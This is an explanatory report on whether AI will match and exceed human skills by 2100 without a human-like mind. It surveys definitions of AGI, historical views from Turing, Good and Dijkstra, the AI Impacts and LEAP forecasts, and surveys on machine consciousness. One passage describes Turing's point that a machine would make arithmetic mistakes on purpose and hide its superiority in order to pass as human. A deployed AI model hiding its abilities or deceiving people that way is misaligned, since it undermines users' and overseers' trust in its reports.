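# Will AI match and exceed human skills by 2100, and will it do so without a human-like mind?

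## The two questions, and what "human-like mind" can mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that do what people do by thinking, such as proving a theorem, reading a scan or holding a conversation. Forecasts of when such machines will equal people are about as old as the field. One is that machines will match and then exceed human skills before 2100, and that they will do so without minds like ours.

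The question contains two claims. The first is about what machines will be able to do, and how well. The second is about what goes on inside them while they do it. Either can be true while the other is false, and each combination describes a plausible future.

| | Machines have human-like minds | Machines have minds unlike ours, or none |
|---|---|---|
| Machines match and exceed human skills by 2100 | Engineers copy a brain neuron by neuron and run the copy faster than the original. It beats the best people at their own work, reasoning much as they do. | Successors of today's language models and game engines do every job better than people, by steps that no person follows. |
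| Machines fall short in 2100 | Researchers build a machine that learns, errs and perhaps feels as a person does, but it runs slowly and never gets past the level of an average student. | Progress stalls. Machines write software and prove theorems by methods of their own, and still cannot nurse a patient or run a school. |

The forecast corresponds to the top right cell. It is true only if both claims are true, so it cannot be more probable than the less probable claim. Someone who gives the first claim an 80% chance, and the second a 70% chance if the first comes true, should give the forecast a 56% chance.

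The two claims are logically independent, but a person may still think that the facts link them. Anyone convinced that some skills require human understanding or feeling will assign almost no probability to the top right cell and divide the rest among the other three. Much of the disagreement about the forecast is about whether that conviction is right.

### What "match and exceed" leaves open

Two people can agree on every fact about the machines of 2100 and still disagree about whether AI has matched and exceeded human skills, because the answer depends on at least five choices about what that phrase means.

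Whether AI matches human skills depends on which people it is compared with. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" scheme grades systems by the share of people they outperform. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with broad human-level ability, though definitions differ. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) gives the cut-offs: a "competent" system outperforms more than 50% of people, an "expert" more than 90%, a "virtuoso" more than 99%, and a "superhuman" system everyone. These percentages mean little without a specified comparison group. A good school course in organic chemistry is enough to outperform 90% of adults at the subject, but it takes a career to outperform 90% of chemists. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, and they treat beating the sample's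 median as a much weaker result than reaching its 99th percentile. They acknowledge that no practical sample is likely to capture the full range of human ability. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses the well-educated individual as its standard and explicitly rejects the pooled knowledge of all such individuals. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, set a higher standard for superintelligence, describing it as a system more capable than large organisations of people.

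The answer also depends on which tasks count. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects definitions that range from machines that could do most paid human work to an intellect that greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains. Machines may be able to do most tasks decades before they can do every task, since a single task they can't do is enough to make "every" false. The list of tasks also keeps growing. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects to performance-based definitions because nobody could ever finish testing a machine against such a list.

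The definitions differ more sharply over physical work. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has spoken of a system that can do pretty much any "cognitive task" a person can, and *AI Must Embrace Specialization* faults the phrase for seeming to leave out things like walking. *A Definition of AGI* deliberately leaves out motor skills because it is concerned with the mind, not the quality of the motors and sensors attached to it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) points out that, under definitions that include physical work, a system could be a national security concern and still not count as AGI because it cannot fold clothes or drive a car. The ordinary word "skills" surely covers a plumber's and a nurse's, so a forecast about human skills should include physical work.

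A machine may also be able to do a job that nobody gives it. A country might, for example, forbid machines to pass prison sentences however well they did it. *A Definition of AGI* states that it does not directly predict automation, and Genewein and colleagues leave out legal limits and robotics, though they grant that both will matter greatly. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the milestone in the AI Impacts surveys of researchers, concerns what machines can do, but its definition also includes cost, because unaided machines must do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

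Cost could decide a forecast about 2030 but probably not one about 2100, provided that computing costs keep falling at something like the current rate for another decade or two. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At fourfold a year, work that costs a billion dollars today would cost about a quarter of a million in six years and just under a thousand dollars in ten. They add that more advanced systems may need much more computing, which would offset some of the saving.

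### Three senses of "human-like mind"

The second claim is vaguer than the first, because a machine's mind could resemble ours in three different ways: in its pattern of abilities, in how it works, or in what it experiences.

The ability profile is the pattern of what a system does well and badly. Human abilities tend to occur together, so someone who can explain a contract can almost certainly count the chairs in the room. A pocket calculator, however, can divide twelve-digit numbers instantly but can do only arithmetic. To measure a system's profile, Burnell and colleagues propose dividing cognition into ten faculties, including memory, attention, reasoning and social cognition, testing the system on each, and recording what percentage of the human sample it beats. The resulting "cognitive profile" may be fairly level, or it may have peaks and gaps that no person's profile would have.

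Process means the internal steps and representations by which a system gets its answers. Suppose two drivers reach the same house, one by remembered landmarks and the other by satellite navigation. Their arrival doesn't show which method each used, but a closed road or a dead battery soon would. Burnell and colleagues deliberately leave process out, following the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between what a system accomplishes and how it does so. They expect that artificial systems will turn out to have cognitive processes that people lack. Whether two processes are alike also depends on how much detail is considered, since both drivers planned a route when their methods are described coarsely.

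A system has experience, also called consciousness, if there is something it is like to be that system. A smoke alarm and a sleeper who wakes up coughing both detect smoke, but only the sleeper feels discomfort.

The three senses don't always occur together. A dog very probably feels pain, though its abilities are nothing like ours. A chatbot tuned to type slowly and make occasional mistakes could show a human pattern of strengths and errors while working by quite different steps. The neuron-by-neuron copy of a brain would share our process, at least at the level of neurons. But if it ran a thousand times faster than the original, it could read a library in a weekend, which no human can do, and philosophers would still disagree about whether it felt anything. So a machine can be "without a human-like mind" in one sense but not in another, and evidence about one sense does not automatically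 apply to the others.

### Turing, Good and Dijkstra

The mathematician Alan Turing tried to avoid the second question. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) called "Can machines think?" too meaningless to deserve discussion and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Then a machine takes the man's part. Turing requires only that the interrogator be wrong as often as before. He expected machines to play the game well in about fifty years.

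This definition is deliberately narrow and based on behaviour. Participants type their answers so that looks, voice and strength don't count, because Turing saw no more sense in penalising a machine for failing at beauty contests than a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. He also raised the obvious objection that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a man does. He called this objection very strong, but answered that it need not trouble anyone if a machine can play the game well. Turing therefore treats passing as enough to count as thinking but not as a requirement, since a machine that thinks in an alien way might fail.

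One of Turing's sample exchanges shows that his game is poorly suited to judging whether machines exceed human skills. The interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and after half a minute gets the answer 105621. The right answer is 105721. Turing doesn't comment on the error there, but later in the paper he explains that a machine built for the game would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose, since its accuracy would otherwise give it away. The game rewards a human range of abilities, real or faked, so a machine better than people at everything would have to hide its superiority to win.

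Turing was more careful about conscious experience than his reputation suggests. The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had argued in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing replied that, taken to the extreme, this standard would stop each person from concluding that anyone else thinks, and that people instead follow a "polite convention" that everyone does. He accepted that consciousness is mysterious, but he did not think anyone had to solve the mystery before answering his question.

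The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing during the war, set a higher standard. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined such a machine as one that can far surpass "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". It must far outdo the best person at every intellectual activity, but it need not do physical work. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". A critic had said on television that nobody needs a machine as clever as a man, because people can already make human brains by having children. Good thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build a machine that clever could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost.

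Good's view of the second claim, at least for the first such machine, is less often remembered. He expected a vast artificial neural network, designed partly by analogy with the brain, that would learn from reward and punishment much as a child does. He thought man would probably build it "in his own image". He declined to guess about later machines, because other machines would design them. He also listed whether a machine could feel pain among the ethical problems. So Good, who wrote a founding text on machines that surpass people, belongs nearer the top left cell of the table than the top right.

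The line people now quote most on this subject comes from the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who said in *The threats to computing science* (1984) that the question of whether machines can think is about as relevant as the question of whether submarines can swim. The remark works well against disputes about words. Whether a submarine "swims" depends on how English speakers use the verb, and the answer doesn't change how fast the boat goes. The remark works less well against the second claim once the three senses of "human-like mind" are separated. Whether a machine reasons by steps like ours is a matter of fact rather than word choice, and so, on most views, is whether it suffers.

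In the same talk, Dijkstra also attacked as a "dogma" the belief that machines can do whatever people do, only better and cheaper. As evidence, he cited the case of a telephone company whose computer could not hold his order for more than thirty days.

### The AI fallacy

Many people believe that machines will not match human experts because machines do not think as experts do. Daniel Susskind and Richard Susskind (2018), in *The Future of the Professions*, call this the "AI fallacy", the mistake of assuming that a machine can match an expert's results only by copying the expert's thinking.

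They came to it through their own mistake. In the 1980s, people built "expert systems" by asking a specialist to explain how he solved problems and turning his explanation into rules. One of these, the Latent Damage System of 1988, contained a leading lawyer's knowledge of a single British statute. People used it to find out whether the statute applied to them and when their time to sue ran out. A chess champion couldn't explain his play this way, and would offer a few tips and then appeal to intuition. Great chess therefore seemed impossible to automate, until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 using a different method.

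The Susskinds reject the argument that no machine will match an expert because it would have to copy the expert's thinking, which nobody can set down. They don't dispute that nobody can set this thinking down, but they deny that a machine has to copy it. Deep Blue matched experts without copying their thinking, and one clear exception is enough to refute a claim about every case.

This has only a modest effect on the forecast. The failure of an argument for impossibility leaves its conclusion unsupported, but does not make it false. Even if a further skill doesn't require a human-like mind, somebody still has to find another way for a machine to do it. Chess was a favorable case because it has fixed rules and an undisputed winner.

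The harder cases begin with judgements about what is worthwhile. The Susskinds ask what problem judgement solves, rather than how a machine could exercise it. They answer that it deals with uncertainty, which they think machines can often handle better than people. Their example is a Stanford program that compares a photograph of a skin lesion with 129,450 past cases, more than a dermatologist could expect to see in a lifetime. This is persuasive for a diagnosis, because the lesion either is cancerous or is not. But a patient who asks a doctor whether to go through with a risky operation at eighty is also uncertain about what would be worth it, and past cases can't answer that in the same way.

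Richard Susskind (2018) takes the idea further in *AI, work and 'outcome-thinking'*. He told a gathering of neurosurgeons that patients want health, not neurosurgeons. In online courts the parties submit their arguments electronically, so a robot's inability to deliver a closing speech no longer matters. He concedes that some ways of working may be valuable in themselves (though he struggles to find examples), that a new system may need parts of the old one to feed it, and that what clients want may not be what they need. His examples are also problematic as evidence for the first claim, because they show demand for a skill disappearing rather than a machine acquiring it. The judges in his online courts are still human, and a drug that made brain surgery unnecessary would not have matched a surgeon's skill.

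Richard Susskind's later book, *How to Think About AI*, distinguishes process-thinkers, who care how a system works, from outcome-thinkers, who care what it delivers. According to LLRX's review of the book, *Richard Susskind on AI for Lawyers*, he uses the contrast to explain why the linguist Noam Chomsky could think AI nearly worthless while the statesman Henry Kissinger thought it momentous. The contrast closely matches the two claims in this report. Outcome-thinking suits the claim that AI will match and exceed human skills, while the claim that it will do so without a human-like mind calls for process-thinking.

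The AI fallacy does not settle that second claim, because a machine can resemble people without anyone trying to copy them. Training a system on an enormous amount of human writing might produce human-like steps as a by-product. HR Magazine's *Asking if AI is smarter than us is the wrong approach* reports Daniel Susskind telling a conference that AI "doesn't think, it isn't conscious", and that this doesn't matter because it can do the tasks in other ways. He may well be right about the tasks. Whether the machines think or feel needs separate evidence, and Deep Blue's win over Kasparov is not evidence about systems built in a completely different way.

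## What surveyed researchers and forecasters expect by 2100

The most direct evidence on whether AI will match and exceed human skills by 2100 comes from surveys of AI researchers. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has asked them nearly the same questions in four rounds since 2016. Their answers mostly support the claim, but the forecast dates differ by half a century depending on whether the question is about "tasks" or "occupations".

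### The AI Impacts surveys

For each round of its survey, AI Impacts invites researchers who have recently published at leading AI venues. It used two conferences in 2022, NeurIPS and ICML, and has used six venues since 2023. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report response rates of 17% for 2022 and 15% for 2023, which they consider normal for a large survey of experts. AI Impacts carried out the latest round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian news site Portfolio (2026) reports that the team sent 19,874 invitations for this round and received 2,052 replies, or 10%. The team then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580.

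A low response rate biases a survey only if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. AI enthusiasts might be more likely to answer a questionnaire about the future of AI. To guard against this, Grace and colleagues paid participants and revealed little about the subject beforehand, and they found no sign of a large bias. Only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents had thought extensively about when machines would become smarter than people, so the sample wasn't dominated by people already preoccupied with the question.

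Another bias probably makes the dates too late. The survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues it draws on. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at those companies. If academics also expect later dates, a sample with more company researchers would give earlier ones. This is weak evidence, though, because the study had only 25 interviews and asked a somewhat different question.

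The survey has two questions about machines overtaking people. The first is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which covers every task. The second is about full automation of labour (FAOL), which arrives when somebody could build machines to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. For both questions, respondents were told to consider feasibility rather than adoption, and to ignore work for which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

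Respondents don't simply name a year. Each gives three pairs of a year and a probability, for example a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080. Grace and colleagues then fit a gamma distribution to the three points. This is a smooth curve that starts at zero in the year of the survey and climbs towards 100%. Two numbers determine it, one for its shape and one for how far it stretches in time, so it usually passes close to the three points rather than exactly through them. Finally, they average the curves. If F₁(t) is the first respondent's probability that the milestone arrives by year t, and so on for all N respondents, the combined forecast is

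P(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)] / N

and the headline date is the year in which P(t) reaches 50%.

| Round | Respondents | HLMI, 50% year | FAOL, 50% year | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Some of these figures differ slightly in other sources. The 2022 date for HLMI was 2059 until the team corrected its code and cleaned its data, as Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) explain in the preprint of the 2023 survey. Some accounts give the first FAOL date as 2138 rather than 2136.

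An average of this kind can describe a view that nobody holds. If half the respondents gave HLMI a 90% chance by 2042 and the other half gave it 10%, the average would be 50%. Real respondents are less polarised, but they still disagree widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem (one of a handful of famous open problems in mathematics) by 2040, and another quarter gave it only 30%. AI researchers don't seem fully aware of how divided they are, since only 10% of those asked in 2023 thought they disagreed "a lot" with the typical researcher about when HLMI would arrive.

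The gamma curve also cannot represent the view that a milestone may never arrive, because it always climbs towards 100%. If a researcher thinks there is a 30% chance that machines will never do everything, the fitted curve will eventually overstate the probability that researcher gives to the milestone. The error grows for later dates, which is a problem for a forecast about 2100.

The forecast dates have nevertheless moved much earlier. In the AI Impacts series, the expected wait for HLMI fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 years at the end of 2024, a drop of 27 years in eight years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a "moving horizon", in which forecasters place AGI about 15 to 25 years ahead whenever they are asked, though this finding depends on limited data. The AI Impacts series hasn't followed that pattern so far, but it has only recently entered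 the 15-to-25-year band. If it stays there for the next few rounds, it will fit the pattern.

Expectations about particular tasks have moved much less consistently. Between 2022 and 2023, the expected date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, while the dates for 32 specific tasks moved one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. Smaller changes are natural for tasks that respondents already expected within a decade or so. It is harder to explain why 15 of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts had also asked about in 2016 had later dates in the newer surveys, even though respondents now expected HLMI sooner.

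### How the wording changes the dates

A framing effect is a change in people's answers caused by how a question is phrased rather than by its content. Grace's team tests for one in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) by dividing respondents at random into two halves. One half estimates how many years it will take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimates the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. Both questions measure the same probability curve, so they should give the same result.

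In 2023, the forecast reached 50% in 2040 among respondents given fixed probabilities, but not until 2057 among those given fixed years. Grace and colleagues don't know which framing is more accurate, so they weight the two equally, which gives the published date of 2047.

This makes it hard to tell whether HLMI will arrive in the 2040s or the 2050s. It affects the trend toward earlier dates less, because the earlier rounds also used both framings, and even the framing that produced later dates in 2023 put HLMI sooner (34 years away) than the two combined had in 2022 (37 years away). It hardly affects the forecast for 2100, since both dates fall more than forty years before then.

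The choice of how to combine the answers also matters. In the 2016 survey, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the median respondent gave FAOL a 50% chance within 100 years, which means by 2116. The averaged curves for the same survey don't reach 50% until 2136. A median ignores how far out the most sceptical half of the answers lie, while an average of curves gives every sceptic's low probabilities full weight. (The framing may account for part of the difference, as the median seems to come only from respondents with fixed probabilities.)

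The gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts is a more serious problem. Jobs consist of tasks, including deciding which task to do next, as a head teacher must. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every job, so FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI. Yet respondents in the latest round put FAOL 56 years later.

Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and say they don't know what causes it. The survey assigns its questions at random, so the cause can't be that more sceptical people happened to answer the FAOL question. One possibility is that only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. For this to explain a gap of half a century, though, respondents would have to think a major disruption, such as a war or collapse, very likely. Another possibility is that people answer the FAOL question after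 predicting when machines will be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then naming an occupation they expect to be among the last to be automated. Having just thought of the hardest case they can, they may well give a later date than someone who only reads the phrase "every task".

Grace and colleagues also suggest that people may think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". The occupations that respondents expected to be automated last don't fit this explanation very well. Computing and mathematics was the largest category, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77 and health care with 56. If respondents saw physical work as the main obstacle, they should have named electricians and carers more often than mathematicians. AI researchers apparently think that work like their own will take the longest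 to automate.

In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, suggests instead that respondents may expect people to bar machines from at least one job. That would explain the gap only if many respondents overlooked the instruction to think about feasibility and not adoption. This is quite possible, since people do overlook instructions in long questionnaires.

The forecasts show a similar inconsistency even when the questions don't mention occupations. The 2023 respondents gave AI a 50% chance of solving a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, by 2050. But they gave a 50% chance that HLMI, which could do every task, including that one, would arrive by 2047.

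In the *FAQ* about its methods, AI Impacts defends researchers' estimates of the risk of human extinction by pointing out that four differently worded questions produced similar answers. Such consistency is a good test of whether a survey has measured a settled opinion. The dates researchers gave for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) fail this test because they vary with the wording of the question.

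The surveys still carry some information about 2100. A respondent who noticed the inconsistency could fix it by moving FAOL forward or by moving HLMI back. Moving FAOL all the way forward makes human-level machines by 2100 considerably more likely than not, because the 50% date would be 2042 and there would be 58 years to spare. Moving HLMI all the way back makes them about as likely as not, because the 50% date would be 2098. (With the 2023 figures it would have been 2116, and the chance by 2100 would have been below half.)

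Another result from 2023 slightly supports the earlier date. Grace and colleagues asked researchers what fraction of the way to human level their area had come since they joined it, and projected the same pace forward. The median area would reach human level in 19 years, which is close to the 24 years that respondents gave for HLMI and far from the 93 they gave for FAOL. The projection assumes that the remaining progress will be no harder than the progress so far, which a sceptic would dispute.

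### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which includes AI scientists, people in the industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments). In the eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the institute asked about AGI, using a more precise definition than most.

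*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, defines AGI as a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions. It must be able to outperform "the 90th percentile professional human employee" in every primarily non-physical occupation, in every sector, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks that those employees perform. Running it must also cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The human standard is fixed at its 2025 level, so it doesn't rise if AI helps professionals get better at their jobs.

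The median expert gave an 80% probability that most LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If they do agree, the median expert expects it to happen by 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

It is easy to misread the date of 2050 as the year with even odds, but it applies only if the event happens this century. The overall chance by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and by 2065 it is about 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%. Even odds therefore fall somewhere in the late 2050s. (This treats the medians as if they came from a single person, which is good enough for a rough figure.)

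LEAP's milestone is easier in most respects than HLMI, the one in the AI Impacts survey. It excludes physical work and allows the machine to fail at a tenth of the tasks and to cost five times as much as a person. HLMI allows none of this, yet the AI Impacts respondents give it even odds by 2042, roughly fifteen years before LEAP's experts do the same for a less capable machine. The two groups contain different people, and LEAP also requires that somebody sell the system and that most panelists acknowledge it, but these differences hardly seem large enough to outweigh the exclusion of physical work. It seems more likely that any group's dates for such milestones are uncertain by at least a couple of decades.

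The requirement that panelists acknowledge the system has drawn the objection that a LEAP forecast about AGI is a forecast of what the panel will say, which may differ from what is true. A forecaster who is sure that AGI will exist by 2060 should still give a low probability if she thinks her colleagues will refuse to call it AGI, and should give a high one if she thinks they are easily impressed.

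Readers raised this objection when the institute presented its first results in *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. The institute had asked experts about a scenario of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 and reported the answer as an ordinary probability. After the criticism, it reworded the result to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario as the best match for the state of AI in 2030. An expert who was certain that progress would be slow, but expected a fifth of the panel to exaggerate, would still have answered 20%.

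The AGI question is better in this respect because its answer is at least a real probability, namely the chance that more than half the panel will agree. But agreement can still differ from fact, and a recent poll suggests that the difference could be large. The news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% of them said AGI already exists. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Only 3.9% thought nobody could ever build one. The poll was small and online, so its percentages shouldn't carry much weight, but it shows that researchers can disagree about whether AGI has arrived even when they judge the same machines by the same definition.

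### The 2022 tournament and Metaculus

The institute had asked a similar question four years earlier, in its 2022 tournament, which Karger and colleagues (2023) describe in *Forecasting Existential Risks*. The participants were 88 superforecasters, 59 experts on AI, nuclear weapons or biological risks, and 15 people who study existential risk in general. They estimated the probability that Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who has written extensively about machines that surpass people, would affirm by 2100 that AGI exists. The median estimate was 74.8% among superforecasters and 85% among all experts.

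Using Bostrom as the judge avoids the problem of a divided panel, but forecasters then have to guess one man's opinion. He is also unlikely to be alive to judge in 2100, when he would be 127. Still, the figures are close to LEAP's 80%, even though ChatGPT and later AI developments came between the two forecasts. A forecaster who thought in 2022 that AGI would probably arrive by 2100 didn't need to change that probability much on learning that it might arrive early in the period. Because such news has little effect on forecasts for 2100, it is hard to tell whether 80% reflects careful thought or just means "probably".

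Much earlier dates come from Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter a forecast. On 26 July 2026, its list of AGI questions showed a date of 23 August 2028 for "weakly general AI", from about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", from about 1,900. Grace and colleagues report that the site's median moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025.

These milestones are also easier than HLMI. The harder of the two requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test, assemble a model car and do well on sets of exam and programming questions. A machine could do all of this and still be unable to run a restaurant. So although Metaculus's date is ten years earlier than AI Impacts', its forecasters aren't necessarily more optimistic about the same thing.

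Metaculus forecasters are also self-selected, whereas AI Impacts decides whom to invite to its survey and can compare those who reply with those who don't. People who find AGI fascinating are more likely to answer a Metaculus question about it, and to keep updating their forecasts, than people who think it a distant fantasy. Metaculus can partly correct for this by giving more weight to forecasters with better records, but nobody yet has a record on the arrival of AGI.

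### What people expect about the second claim

Surveys have much less to offer on whether the machines will have human-like minds, and they bear on the three senses very unevenly.

The evidence on AI's ability profile is indirect. Respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey expected AI to be able to build a payment-processing website within about five years, wire a new house within 17, research and write a high-quality machine learning paper within 19, and prove theorems publishable in a top mathematics journal within 22. If they are right, machines will for a decade or two do some skilled work quickly and well but be worse than an apprentice electrician at wiring a house, a pattern of abilities very unlike a human's. We can infer little from these dates about what happens afterwards. HLMI by definition beats people at everything, but its margin could still be enormous in one skill and tiny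 in another.

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reports the survey that comes closest to asking directly how AI will match human skills. Müller and Bostrom surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013, and their 170 respondents gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050. The survey defined this as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, which is a lower standard than HLMI as AI Impacts defines it. Respondents also chose, from a list, any number of research approaches that might contribute most to high-level machine intelligence.

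The most popular answer was cognitive science, with 48%. Integrated cognitive architectures (programs that combine memory, reasoning and perception, often modelled on human psychology) and algorithms from computational neuroscience each got 42%. Artificial neural networks got 40%, large datasets 36% and whole brain emulation (copying a brain in software) 29%.

So the experts of that time leaned towards approaches that start from the human mind or brain. This is only weak evidence against the second claim, because engineers can take an idea from neuroscience and build something that works quite differently, as aircraft designers did with birds' wings. The ranking is also dated. Today's language models came mostly from neural networks, huge datasets and faster hardware, all of which ranked below cognitive science. Answers also varied widely between groups. Among people at conferences devoted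 to AGI, 46% chose whole brain emulation, while none of the most-cited AI researchers did.

More recently, 52.4% of the researchers in the Cybernews poll said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% said that current methods are enough, and 26.2% said that they might be. In the same poll, 66% said that AGI already exists or will arrive within five years, by about 2031, so at least 18% must believe this and also that AGI needs a breakthrough. The poll had no question about what sort of breakthrough they had in mind. Future systems could work more like people than present ones do if it is a kind of learning that brains do and machines don't, or less like people if it is something no brain does.

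Grace and colleagues asked in 2023 whether users of a typical leading AI system in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for its choices, and 61% of respondents thought this unlikely or very unlikely. This suggests that AI may not have a human-like mind, but doesn't establish it, because people are also often wrong about why they did something.

In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the American public. The median researcher gave a 25% chance that AI systems with subjective experience will exist by 2034 and a 70% chance by 2100. The public's medians were 30% and 60%. The median researcher also gave a 10% chance that such systems will never exist, and the median member of the public gave 25%.

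For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts in digital minds research, AI, philosophy and forecasting. A digital mind is a computer system with subjective experience. The experts gave median probabilities of 90% that digital minds are possible in principle, 50% that someone will create one by 2050, and 65% that someone will do so by 2100.

Both groups think it more likely than not that some machines will feel something by the end of the century. These forecasts deserve less trust than the forecasts of ability, which have faults of their own. Being good at building neural networks gives a researcher no special insight into which physical systems have experiences, and people who work on digital minds are more likely than most philosophers to think that digital minds are possible. The larger problem is checking the forecasts. Forecasters will be able to see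 whether a machine can wire a house in 2045, but they may never find out whether it feels anything, because there is no agreed test for that.

### Putting the two claims together

The figures from these surveys can't be combined into a single probability for the forecast as a whole without an estimate of how likely ability and experience are to occur together. If machines have a 0.8 chance of matching human ability by 2100, as in the LEAP survey, and machine experience has a 0.7 chance of existing by then, as in the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, the chance of ability without experience could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3.

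Given a 0.8 chance of human-level machine ability and a 0.7 chance of machine experience, the chance of ability without experience is between 0.1 and 0.3. It can't exceed 0.3 because that is the chance that machine experience doesn't exist. It is lowest if machine experience appears only in futures where machines also have human-level ability, which would account for 0.7 of the 0.8 and leave 0.1. The exact figure depends on how ability and experience are connected.

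| If machine experience… | Ability and experience | Ability without experience | Experience without ability | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| comes only with human-level ability | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.20 |
| has nothing to do with ability | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| goes with ability as rarely as the numbers allow | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 |

On these numbers, the forecast that machines will match people and feel nothing is probably wrong. But the claim that machines will lack human-like minds is broader than the claim that they will feel nothing. A machine whose experiences resembled ours no more than a bat's do would count as having experience in the table, but it would not have a human-like mind in the third sense. The calculation leaves out the process and ability-profile senses because no survey here gives a number for them.

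The calculation is only an illustration. The 0.8 comes from a panel predicting its own agreement about non-physical work, and the 0.7 comes from different people who were asked about any AI system at all. For example, if someone in 2090 ran a simulated mouse brain that felt pain, machine experience would exist even if the most capable machines, which did the world's work, felt nothing.

Medians from separate questions can also hide what individuals believe. For example, one forecaster might give 0.9 to ability and 0.2 to experience, a second 0.8 and 0.9, and a third 0.3 and 0.7. The medians are again 0.8 and 0.7. If these were one person's estimates, the probability of ability without experience would be between 0.1 and 0.3. Yet the first forecaster must give it at least 0.7, and the second can give it no more than 0.1. To learn what experts think about the whole forecast, researchers would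 have to ask the same people both questions, and also how likely they think it is that the machines that surpass humans will be the ones that have experiences.

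## How earlier forecasts of machine ability turned out

People have been predicting machines with human abilities for more than 75 years, and many of their forecasts can now be checked. The famous early ones were much too optimistic. Since about 2022, forecasters have mostly underestimated how well machines would do on tests.

### Turing's prediction

In 1950, Turing predicted that by about 2000, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of telling a machine from a person after five minutes of questions.

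The first strong evidence that a machine can do this came 25 years late. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran the game with 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. In each of the 1,023 games they analysed, an interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then chose which one was human. A machine as convincing as the average person would be chosen as the human in half its games.

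OpenAI's GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games when instructed to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang, rarely writes more than five words and doesn't know much about the world. Meta's Llama 3.1 won 56% playing the same character. When instructed only to seem human, GPT-4.5 won 36%, Llama 3.1 won 38%, and OpenAI's older GPT-4o won 21%. ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, won 23%.

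GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.1 beat Turing's 30% with or without the character, but 30% is a low threshold. ELIZA won 27% of its games against the Prolific participants, some of whom thought it was too rude to be an AI. GPT-4.5's best result is much more impressive, because interrogators picked it over a real person 73% of the time.

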